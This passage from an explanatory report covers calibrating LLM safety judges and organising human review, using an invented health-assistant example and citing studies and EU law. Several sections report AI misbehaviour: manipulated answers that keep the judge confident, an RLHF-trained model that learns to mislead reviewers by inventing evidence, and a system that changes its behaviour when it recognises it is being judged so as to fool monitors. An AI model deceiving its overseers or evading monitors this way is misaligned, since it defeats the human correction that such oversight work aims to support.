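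For a safety judge, the most important groups are the unsafe and safe answers. In the original mix of 10,000 answers, the judge disagrees with the physicians on 5.25%. With an α of 0.1 and a large enough calibration set, the procedure would let the judge decide every case, including the 50 unsafe answers it passes.

The developer should therefore limit wrong acceptances directly. One way is to calibrate on unsafe answers only and count those that the judge passes with confidence above the threshold. If it passes 8 of 300 this way, the upper bound on the rate of wrong acceptances among unsafe answers is 4.3%. This bound doesn't depend on how common unsafe answers are, but the 300 still have to resemble the unsafe answers that the assistant will produce.

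#### Cases unlike the calibration set

Like the conformal intervals for numerical scores, the bound assumes that calibration cases and future cases come from the same source. Even a change in the mix of familiar questions can invalidate the bound. If verdicts on pregnancy questions grew from 10% to 30% of the accepted verdicts and the error rate within each group stayed the same, the overall error rate would rise from 5.5% to about 14%.

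A threshold can still work after some shifts in the data. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on responses from one set of chat models and tested it on responses from others. It met its 85% target in 91.0% of runs, although coverage was only 55.4%. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later and kept the old thresholds. Fewer than half of the pages were the same, but the error rates stayed within their limits.

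These results are encouraging for gradual changes, but they don't show that a threshold still works for a new topic or a new kind of user. In both experiments, the questions came from the same source as before, and only the models or the search results changed.

#### Manipulated answers

Attacks also break the assumption that future cases resemble the calibration set. Suppose the true error rate among accepted verdicts is 5.5%. Manipulated answers then make up 5% of accepted verdicts, and the judge confidently misjudges all of them. The error rate rises to 0.95 × 5.5% + 5%, or 10.2%, which is over the limit. The threshold doesn't filter out these errors, because the successful manipulations are the ones that leave the judge's confidence high.

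Manipulation can also produce a subgroup with a high error rate. If every manipulated answer comes from the same few users, those users get a wrong verdict nearly every time while the average error rate barely changes. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge in *SCOPE* that strategic behaviour by the evaluated models may weaken their guarantee, and Jung and colleagues did not test manipulated answers.

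Adding manipulated answers to the calibration set helps only while the mix of attacks stays the same. If the judge is as confident about manipulated answers as about genuine ones, no threshold can separate them, and the developer has to fix the judge itself. The developer also has to do this when a policy is trained against the judge.

### When to recalibrate

Each of these failures leaves different signs, and some of them appear only if people check verdicts that the system has accepted.

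| Problem | What the developer may notice | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New questions or a new version of the assistant | Coverage or the distribution of confidence scores changes | Label a random sample of current answers and recalibrate |
| A weak subgroup | Errors cluster in one topic, language or type of verdict | Calibrate that group separately or send it to people |
| Manipulated answers | Coverage stays level or rises while people find more wrong acceptances | Send answers from that source to people, repair the judge, then recalibrate |

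Coverage is easy to monitor because it needs no labels, but it can stay the same while errors increase, so the developer also needs people to label a regular random sample of accepted verdicts. With 100 labels a month and an alarm at 11 or more disagreements, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% if the true disagreement rate is 5.5%. The alarm would almost certainly go off if the rate rose to 20%, but the chance is only about 42% at a rate of 10%. Small increases take several months or a larger sample to detect.

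Some changes call for recalibration before any errors appear. Badshah and colleagues list a new task, a new judge and a new model under evaluation. A new prompt or revised criteria also call for it, because they can change both the verdicts and the confidence attached to them. Adversarial training does too, so a developer should finish any such training before calibrating the judge.

The labels for recalibration must come from a random sample of all current cases. Reviewers' existing labels for cases where the judge abstained aren't enough, because those cases all have low confidence and so provide no information about the verdicts above the threshold. The developer also can't simply reuse the old calibration set. If the developer tries ten prompts on it and keeps the one with the highest coverage, part of that coverage is probably luck. To correct for this, the developer can choose the prompt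 on other labelled cases and keep the calibration set for the final threshold, or divide δ by ten.

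## Deciding which judgements a person should make

When the last judge in a cascade abstains, somebody still has to decide the case. People may also want to decide some cases that the judge would settle with high confidence, because a mistake would do great harm or because those affected are entitled to a human decision. Gu and colleagues call for human oversight of "critical decisions" without defining the term. Five separate arguments support such oversight, and they justify reviewing different cases.

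### Five arguments for human decision

#### People make different mistakes

A second reader is most useful when their mistakes differ from the first reader's. A physician who also misses 10% of unsafe answers would catch 45 of the judge's 50 wrong acceptances if the physician's and the judge's mistakes were independent, but only about 27 if they were as strongly correlated as those of the models Kohli tested.

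The correlation may be high because judges learn from people. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper on Google DeepMind's plans for severe AI risks, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) suggest that tired or unmotivated human raters may have taught reward models to favour long answers by treating length as a sign of quality. A reviewer with the same habit would approve the same bad answers. Human review is therefore more valuable when the reviewer can draw on information beyond the text that the judge has read, as a physician can by looking at a patient's record or phoning a pharmacist.

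#### Someone has to answer for the decision

People harmed by a decision can reasonably expect someone to explain it, correct it and accept the consequences, which a model can't do. Gu and colleagues point out that when a proprietary judge is unfair, there is no clear way to trace the error or hold the model accountable.

However, an organisation can take responsibility for its judge without having anyone read each verdict, just as a manufacturer answers for a machine. Having an employee approve thousands of verdicts may even weaken accountability, because the employee takes the blame without having had time to consider them. This objection is largely right, but accountability still requires a named person who is responsible for the threshold and a reviewer with the authority to reverse a verdict on appeal.

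#### Some questions turn on contested values

The physicians in the back-pain example disagreed about how much risk is acceptable to avoid an unnecessary appointment, which is more a question of values than of medicine. Similarly, Shah and colleagues leave it to society, rather than Google DeepMind, to decide which harms count as severe. If a single LLM judge makes such choices, its preferences also affect every case. Gu and colleagues warn that it might mark down non-standard dialects or push writers towards one style.

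A single reviewer's opinion has no special authority, and if several reviewers share the work, two patients with the same question may get different answers. It is usually better for people to agree on a rule and let the judge apply it. They can then decide the cases the rule doesn't cover and add those decisions to the rule.

#### Human judgement is the standard

A wrong acceptance is, by definition, a disagreement with a human standard. Asking a person therefore seems to replace an approximation with the original.

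For Shah and colleagues, the ideal verdict is the one a person would reach if they understood all the reasons behind an output and had unlimited time to reflect. One person's quick opinion is rarely the standard. A hurried physician only approximates the ideal, perhaps less well than the LLM judge does.

The argument for human judgement is stronger for setting the standard than for applying it. Developers can't measure an LLM judge's errors against a standard the judge itself set, so people have to write the rule and label the test and calibration sets. These tasks justify assigning several careful people to each case, even if the judge later decides most cases alone.

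#### Irreversible harm justifies the cost

Shah and colleagues generally recommend that developers handle risks by releasing a system in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. They make an exception for harms so severe that developers shouldn't wait for one to happen before acting. They also suggest that AI systems acting on a user's behalf check with the user before any important and irreversible action.

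Waiting for a reviewer can also do irreversible harm. A user with chest pain should not have to wait an hour while a physician approves the advice to call an ambulance. The system needs a safe response to give in the meantime, such as fixed emergency advice. Irreversibility is too broad a test on its own, because almost every action has some effect that nobody can undo. The developer must also consider how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and what review would cost.

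### When a person may be the worse choice

People are not always more accurate than an LLM judge. A few of the judges that Han and colleagues tested agreed with human annotators slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other. Gu and colleagues cite a study of bug-report summaries in which an LLM was better at judging the summaries than human evaluators, who had become tired.

People are also slow. A physician who spent three minutes on each answer would need about 454 hours to read the 9,075 answers that the health judge passes. A coding agent that runs a command every few seconds would be of little use if a person had to approve each command.

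Some outputs may be too difficult for people to assess. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. An AI system may also choose an action because of statistical patterns that nobody can put into words, so asking for an explanation might not help. For sufficiently powerful systems, Shah and colleagues therefore don't rely on human overseers alone.

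Other AI systems could help the reviewer. Even expert lawyers would need a long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but they could quickly check a few lines in which a second model claims to have found a flaw. Shah and colleagues cite a study in which people found more bugs in code when a model trained to criticise code helped them. The evidence is less encouraging for debate, where two models argue in front of a judge. In one set of experiments with weaker language models as judges, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. How well people can oversee work beyond their own ability is therefore still unclear.

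A reviewer who is less accurate than the judge overall can still be worth consulting if they catch enough of the judge's errors. But human review adds nothing, even for high-stakes judgements, if no available reviewer can tell a good output from a bad one.

### A rule for when review is worth its cost

Sending a case to a person always costs something, but it prevents harm only if the judge is wrong and the reviewer notices. Let *p* be the chance that the judge is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *H* the harm the error would do and *c* the cost of the review. Review is worth its cost when

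p × d × H > c, or p > c / (d × H).

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the judge's errors and an unsafe health answer does $2,000 of harm on average. A physician paid $100 an hour spends three minutes on each answer, so *c* is $5. The limit on *p* is then 5 / (0.8 × 2,000), or 0.31%.

Only about 0.55% of the answers that the health judge passes are unsafe. Reviewing all 9,075 would cost $45,375, but it would catch 40 of the 50 unsafe answers and so prevent $80,000 of harm. With these figures, the judge isn't good enough to release answers without human review.

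This conclusion is sensitive to the figures. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected saving per review | Cost per review | Worth reviewing on average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8.82 | $5.00 | Yes |
| Each review takes five minutes | $8.82 | $8.33 | Barely |
| Reviewers catch 40% of errors | $4.41 | $5.00 | No |
| An unsafe answer does $1,000 of harm | $4.41 | $5.00 | No |
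| The judge passes 5% of unsafe answers | $4.42 | $5.00 | No |

The rule also leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. If physicians wrongly withheld 5% of the safe answers they read and each mistake cost $100, the expected saving would fall from $8.82 to $3.84, which is less than the cost of the review.

#### Choosing cases by risk and harm

The 0.55% risk is an average, and reviewing only the riskier answers can be better than reviewing all of them. Suppose a confidence score divides the passed answers into a group of 6,000 with 8 unsafe answers and a group of 3,075 with the other 42. The risk is 0.13% in the larger group and 1.4% in the smaller one. Reviewing only the smaller group would cost $15,375 and prevent $67,200 of harm, for a net benefit of $51,825, compared with $34,625 for reviewing everything.

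The saving depends on the estimate of *p* staying accurate. If the assistant learns to write unsafe answers that the judge passes confidently, those answers will join the larger group. With 40 unsafe answers among the 6,000, the true risk would be 0.67%, more than twice the limit, but the old estimate would still be 0.13%. The regular random sample of accepted verdicts therefore has to include the answers that the rule exempts from review.

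The size of the harm matters as much as the chance of error. When *d* is 0.8, a 0.2% chance of an error that would do $1 million of harm justifies up to $1,600 of review, while a 10% chance of one that would do $20 of harm justifies only $1.60. A developer who sent people only the verdicts with the lowest confidence would have them review the second case instead of the first.

The same rule applies to rejected answers. Of the 925 answers that the health judge rejects, 475 are safe, so *p* is 51%. Review is worth $5 if wrongly withholding a safe answer does more than about $12 of harm.

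#### When harm has no agreed price

If people disagree on a price for a death or an unfairly lost job, the developer can use the rule in reverse to calculate the price that a decision implies. If *p* is 0.55%, *d* is 0.8 and *c* is $5, skipping review makes financial sense only if an unsafe answer does less than about $1,134 of harm. The people responsible can ask whether they would defend that figure to a patient. They should count harm to users as well as the company's own losses, because the company pays for the review but users suffer most of the harm from an error.

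For very large harms, the limit on *p* becomes too small to test. If an error would do $100 million of harm and review still costs $5, the limit is about 6 in 100 million. To show with 95% confidence that the judge meets it, a developer would need about 48 million test cases without an error. No realistic test could justify leaving such a decision to the judge, so a person should make it, or the system should not be able to take the action.

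### Judges that seek guidance

The cost rule requires a system to estimate which cases are risky before a person sees them. Shah and colleagues argue that the judge should help with this by flagging cases where it needs guidance. They argue that good oversight takes too many resources to apply to every action of a powerful AI system, so developers use a judge that needs fewer resources and will typically be weaker than the system it oversees. Training cannot prepare this judge for every new situation, so it has to detect when its verdict is unreliable and pass the case on.

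The judge's confidence should therefore predict whether its verdict matches that of the most reliable overseer available, which can be a person, a person with AI assistance or a stronger model. Training on the right cases with a suitable loss, such as cross-entropy, can produce this kind of confidence estimate, but Shah and colleagues note that this doesn't hold for judges derived from general-purpose language models.

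Whether to pass a case on should depend on the action's consequences as well as the judge's uncertainty. Shah and colleagues want the system to let low-consequence actions through with little checking, decide obvious cases quickly, and spend most of its effort on actions that are both consequential and hard to understand. A coding agent could then read a file without much scrutiny, but a long, unclear script that changes a production database would get a thorough check before it runs. A confidence threshold alone would treat both actions the same way if the judge were equally sure about them.

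One proposal is to review actions in several stages of increasing precision, starting with a filter that takes little compute and catches nearly all harmful actions but raises many false alarms. For example, if 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, the filter might flag 500, including all 10. A stronger judge could reduce the 500 to 30, which a person could read. But a harmful action that the filter misses never reaches the stronger judge or the person, so the whole system can't catch more harmful actions than the filter does.

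Shah and colleagues describe a research agenda, not a tested system, and they acknowledge a serious difficulty. A system that recognises that it is being judged may change its behaviour to mislead the judge, and a misled judge may not ask for help. The developer should therefore also send some cases to people based on facts that neither model can alter, such as the type of action. For example, a rule that a person must approve every deletion in a production database would apply even when the judge is confident.

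### What the law requires

Some people have a legal right to human involvement even when the cost rule would not justify it. In the European Union, the main provisions are Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

#### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

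- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system safely.

These duties generally don't require a person to make or confirm every decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

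*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, argues that there is no evidence that such oversight works. The Act addresses automation bias, but making reviewers aware of it doesn't ensure they will catch errors.

Article 14 doesn't apply to high-risk systems yet, because an amendment postponed it shortly before the original date of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament (2026) lists the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

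The earlier date applies to hiring. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that Annex III covers some uses of AI in employment, but not all. A judge that scores job applicants could therefore be subject to Article 14 from December 2027. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives the later date for AI in medical devices. Answering health questions would not by itself make the health assistant a medical device, so its developer would have to check how the law classifies its intended use.

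#### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, was adopted in *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) and gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health information.

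If an employer lets an LLM judge reject job applicants automatically, Article 22 probably applies, because losing a chance at a job is a significant effect. Withholding an answer to a general health question probably doesn't have such an effect, but refusing someone treatment could. The high cost of human review is not one of Article 22's exceptions.

It is less clear how much a person must do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes automated processing as processing "without human intervention". An employer whose staff approved every rejection without reading it would have a weak case that a human had intervened, so reviewers need the time and authority to reach a different decision.

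*Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) explains that legal scholars also disagree about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right. If it is a prohibition, an employer without a valid exception must not make such decisions automatically, even if no applicant objects, whereas if it is a right, applicants may have to invoke it. An employer that provides human review from the start does not have to rely on the second, more permissive reading.

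The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22. In March 2026, *Assessment of the first draft*, by the digital-rights group EDRi, reported that a draft compromise in the Council of the EU appeared to drop these changes. Developers should check the current text before deciding which verdicts need human review.

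## Organising human review so that it catches errors

The cost rule for the health assistant assumed that physicians catch 80% of the judge's errors, which may be optimistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an LLM judge's verdicts on teaching videos, and experts caught 44% of them. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands among a coding agent's requests for approval, paid testers caught 14% of them. In the health example, review was no longer worthwhile if physicians caught only 40% of errors, so its value depends on how the developer organises it.

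### What a reviewer adds to a machine's verdict

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the people or the AI system alone, whichever was better.

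When people did better alone than the AI system, combining the two beat either one alone by 0.46, but when the AI system did better alone, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One of the pooled studies shows this pattern in two tasks on which the AI system was equally accurate.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
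| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine.

Most of the systems in those experiments were not generative models. The same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI system alone, the combinations fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. But the studies barely overlap with the earlier ones and show the same pattern, which makes the pattern more credible.

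Letting a physician overrule every verdict therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions. If the judge is more accurate than the available physicians on some types of question, the developer may get better results by letting those verdicts stand and giving the physicians the questions on which they are stronger. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task also did better, although a comparison across studies can't show that dividing the work caused this.

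### Why reviewers miss errors

#### Deferring to the verdict

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured automation bias in 410 crowdworkers who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided and others saw labels suggested by a language model. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. On the main set of 200 excerpts, unaided groups chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked, while groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions chose 81–87%. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made the workers more confident.

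Deference also distorts measurements of the model. GPT-4's F1 score, which counts both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. If physicians see the health judge's verdicts while labelling its calibration set, the judge will look more accurate than it is, and the developer may set the confidence threshold too low. Agreement between the physicians wouldn't reveal the problem, because seeing the same suggestions can also increase agreement. Unanimous agreement among the five workers rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance.

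This was a subjective task for non-specialists, and physicians might defer less. But even the expert reviewers in *EduPanel* let through more than half of the planted errors, and they objected to 10% of the judge's correct verdicts.

#### Approving too many requests

A reviewer who approves one harmless request after another may stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Users of its coding agent approve 97% of the individual actions it asks permission for, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless.

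Anthropic ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, it replaced the request on the screen with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the company's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they refused about 5%.

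The company was comparing people with its own product. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful, and those who saw 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, the results raise doubts about using people as a second check after the classifier. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, or 5%. Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

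#### Too little time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 reviewers three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. The reviewers also saw which answer a model had chosen and its argument for that choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read. With arguments from the first version of the model, the reviewers were wrong 41–43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Groups of three to five people had set the correct answers without a time limit, so the questions were answerable.

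The experiment didn't vary the time limit, so we can't tell how much of the error was due to haste. A physician who has four minutes can look up one drug interaction, but may not have time to check every claim in a long answer. Extra time isn't always enough, though. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI report that contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to review a piece of code, yet found far fewer planted bugs than language models did. The researchers attribute this to the brevity of the reviews, gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

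#### Persuasive wrong answers

Wen and colleagues mainly studied whether training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to maximise a reward that stands in for human approval. Reviewers judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The programming reviewers were ten students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs.

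| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reviewers worked at least as hard on the later outputs. The trained model had learned to invent supporting evidence, and its faulty programs often passed the tests that the reviewers wrote.

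In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later showed that the training had serious faults. The reward models for the question task never saw the passage, and the policy saw so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. Under these conditions, the policy could only learn to sound right. After they supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the policy no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human study or the other two settings.

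The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it does show that people accept more wrong answers when a model has learned to sound right without being able to check the facts. The health assistant could become such a model if its judge rewards a confident tone and has no information about drug interactions.

#### No power to overrule

A reviewer who spots an error prevents harm only if the objection stops the answer from being released. If physicians catch 80% of errors but managers reverse half of their rejections, the review stops only 40%. Errors also get through when a system automatically releases an answer because nobody has replied in time.

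*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that most research shows people can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. It also argues that requiring oversight anyway creates a false sense of security and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm their algorithms do. The paper reviews existing evidence and doesn't experiment with giving reviewers different powers, so it doesn't show how much a real power to overrule the algorithm would help. It does mean that before relying on reviewers, a developer should have evidence that they catch errors.

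### Designing the review

#### When to show the judge's verdict

The simplest protection against deference is to have physicians record their own verdict before they see the judge's. They can then read the judge's reasons and revise their verdict, and the system keeps both versions. The first version also helps show that the physician checked the output. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that readers can't tell from a record containing only "accept" or "reject" whether someone checked the output or rubber-stamped it.

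The drawback is that people may ignore the judge when it is right. The experts in *EduPanel* changed 17% of their own ratings when the judge was correct and 21% when the researchers had planted an error, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. When the judge and a physician disagree on a serious case, passing it to another physician is safer than expecting the first to reconsider.

#### What evidence to show

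Explanations don't reliably help reviewers. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 meta-analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That could be because people follow a verdict more often when it is explained, and the verdict is usually right. Following verdicts more often would not help reviewers catch the wrong ones.

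In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model had got 46 of them right and 76 wrong. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions it had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance. The average gain over all 122 was about 10 points, so this help was worth giving, but it helped least on the questions the model had got wrong, where human review was most needed.

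The layout of the evidence can also change reviewers' confidence without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked an agent's work. Participants who were shown a long list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but it hardly changed their accuracy. A developer who tests a new review screen should therefore measure how many errors reviewers catch, not only their speed or satisfaction.

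For the answer about St John's wort, the most useful evidence would be an entry from a drug-interaction database, because neither the assistant nor the judge wrote it. The reviewer should see the assistant's argument for its advice last, if at all.

#### Critiques written by a model

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model that criticises code for human reviewers. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and then rank several critiques of the altered code. They trained a reward model on the rankings and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

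Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete or change them, wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of contractors working alone. The contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments, since they removed comments more often than they added them.

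McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate test without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. If that test used a random sample of these answers, part of the difference comes from which answers the critic flagged. Some contractors may also have believed critiques that reported nonexistent problems. The result is still promising for the health assistant, because it concerns errors that an earlier reviewer had missed.

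Later results suggest that the kind of help matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* also tested a second method, built around subtasks. On questions the model had got right, people were about 25 points less accurate with this method than with the two suggested answers, and roughly 8 points less accurate than with no help. A developer should compare reviewers with and without the critic, counting both the unsafe answers they catch and the safe ones they wrongly reject.

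#### Who reviews, and how many

Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest choosing reviewers who are better than the judge on the cases they will receive. A general reviewer can check whether an answer tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, but an answer about ciclosporin needs a pharmacist or a physician. Job titles are only a rough guide to expertise. The contractors in the OpenAI study had a median of five years' experience with Python but still lacked knowledge of particular software libraries. Before assigning reviewers, the developer can test them and the judge on the same labelled cases and compare their errors by topic.

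A second reviewer helps most when neither reviewer knows the other's verdict. If each misses 20% of unsafe answers, both will miss 4% of them if their errors are independent, and about 10% if their errors are as strongly correlated as those of Kohli's nine judges. If a second review of every answer is too expensive, the developer can reserve it for answers that could do severe or irreversible harm.

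#### Planted cases with known answers

Without some cases whose correct verdict is known, nobody can tell whether a reviewer who approves 98% of cases is careless or has received good answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) therefore recommends mixing deliberately wrong labels into the work and rewarding people for finding them. For the health assistant, these would be answers that a panel of physicians has already judged unsafe, shown with a "pass" verdict from the judge. The system must keep these answers from reaching users.

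Adding 50 planted answers to a queue of 1,000 takes about 3.3 extra hours at four minutes each. If the physicians catch 40 of them, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66–90%. A sample of 50 is large enough to detect a sharp drop in attention but too small to rank individual physicians.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. The bugs OpenAI's contractors inserted were more severe and harder to catch than those people had found in ordinary work. Reusing real errors that were discovered later reduces this mismatch, but still leaves out errors nobody has noticed. The queue should also include safe answers with known labels, so that reviewers can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

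#### A right to stop the process

Reviewers need the power to block a single answer, and someone needs the power to suspend the system when the same error keeps appearing. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a process for AI-assisted social science in which the lead researcher can refuse to publish a result. If the researcher refuses because of a design flaw, the evaluation counts this as successfully containing a failure rather than as a failed run.

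That way of counting removes a reason to approve doubtful work, but on its own it would give a perfect score to a reviewer who refused everything, so the developer should also count the good outputs that reviewers block. In the health example, the physician on duty might be able to suspend all answers about a medicine after finding two unsafe ones, without first asking the product team.

Some decisions to call in a human can be automatic. If the classifier for Anthropic's coding agent blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the process.

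### Learning when to defer to a clinician

A confidence threshold sends a case to a person when the judge is likely to be wrong, whether or not the person would do any better. Learned deferral also considers the person's accuracy. In the simplest version, the developer collects cases with known correct verdicts that both the judge and physicians have decided. The developer then estimates how often the judge and the physicians are right at each level of the judge's confidence. The figures below are invented.

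| Judge's confidence | Judge right | Physician right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 97% | 93% | Judge |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 85% | 92% | Physician |
| Below 0.80 | 62% | 61% | A panel, with more evidence |

A threshold of 0.95 would send both lower groups to a single physician, but that physician is no better than the judge on the last group.

Medical researchers have done much of the work on this approach. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to an existing method. In a test on detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, the new method passed 36% of patients to experts, compared with 69% for the old one, and both had an F1 score of 0.96.

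CoDoC, a system from 2023, uses a diagnostic model's confidence scores to combine the strengths of the model and the clinician. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system of this type for staging liver fibrosis. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model was better at recognising early fibrosis. The system divided the cases between them, which reduced the number that needed a radiologist by 73.7–92.0%.

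These systems classify scans or records, which vary much less than a health assistant's answers. The assistant's developer would have to re-estimate both accuracies after changing the assistant, the judge or the group of physicians. The developer should also measure the physicians' accuracy under normal working conditions, because someone who is right 92% of the time in a quiet study may do worse at the end of a long queue. Like a threshold, this form of deferral misses the judge's confident errors.

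### The workload and the errors that remain

Suppose the system escalates to physicians 1,000 of the 9,075 answers that the health judge passes. Reading them takes 67 hours at four minutes each. If they include half of the 50 unsafe answers that the judge wrongly passed, and the physicians catch 80% of that half, they stop 20. The other 30 unsafe answers still reach users, including five that a physician read and approved and 25 that no person saw.

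The table shows how other arrangements would change the result.

| Arrangement | Hours | Unsafe answers caught | Unsafe answers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 67 | 20 | 30 |
| Physicians catch 44%, as the experts in *EduPanel* did | 67 | 11 | 39 |
| Physicians catch everything they read | 67 | 25 | 25 |
| Two physicians read each case, with independent errors | 133 | 24 | 26 |
| Two physicians read each case, with correlated errors | 133 | 22 | 28 |
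| One physician reads each case, plus 1,000 others at random | 133 | 22 | 28 |
| Escalated cases include 40 of the 50 unsafe answers | 67 | 32 | 18 |

Improving the choice of cases to review catches more errors than doubling the review hours. If the two physicians tend to miss the same things, a second reading catches no more errors than reading another 1,000 randomly chosen answers.

Review also stops some good answers. Experts in *EduPanel* wrongly rejected 10% of correct verdicts. If physicians reject safe answers at the same rate, they withhold about 98 of the 975 in the queue. Using the earlier costs of $2,000 for an unsafe answer, $100 for a withheld safe one and $100 for an hour of a physician's time, the net benefit of review is about $23,600. At a catch rate of 44%, it falls to about $5,600.

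These figures assume that the physicians have four minutes per case. If 1,000 cases arrive each week and two physicians can each spend 25 hours on them, they have only three minutes for each. Unless the developer hires more reviewers, the physicians will have to read faster or let a backlog build up. To preserve four minutes per case, the developer can limit the queue to the 750 cases with the highest expected harm. The other 250 then need a safe default, such as a fixed reply that refers the user to a pharmacist, because releasing them unread would defeat the purpose of escalating them.

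## Auditing the system and estimating its overall error

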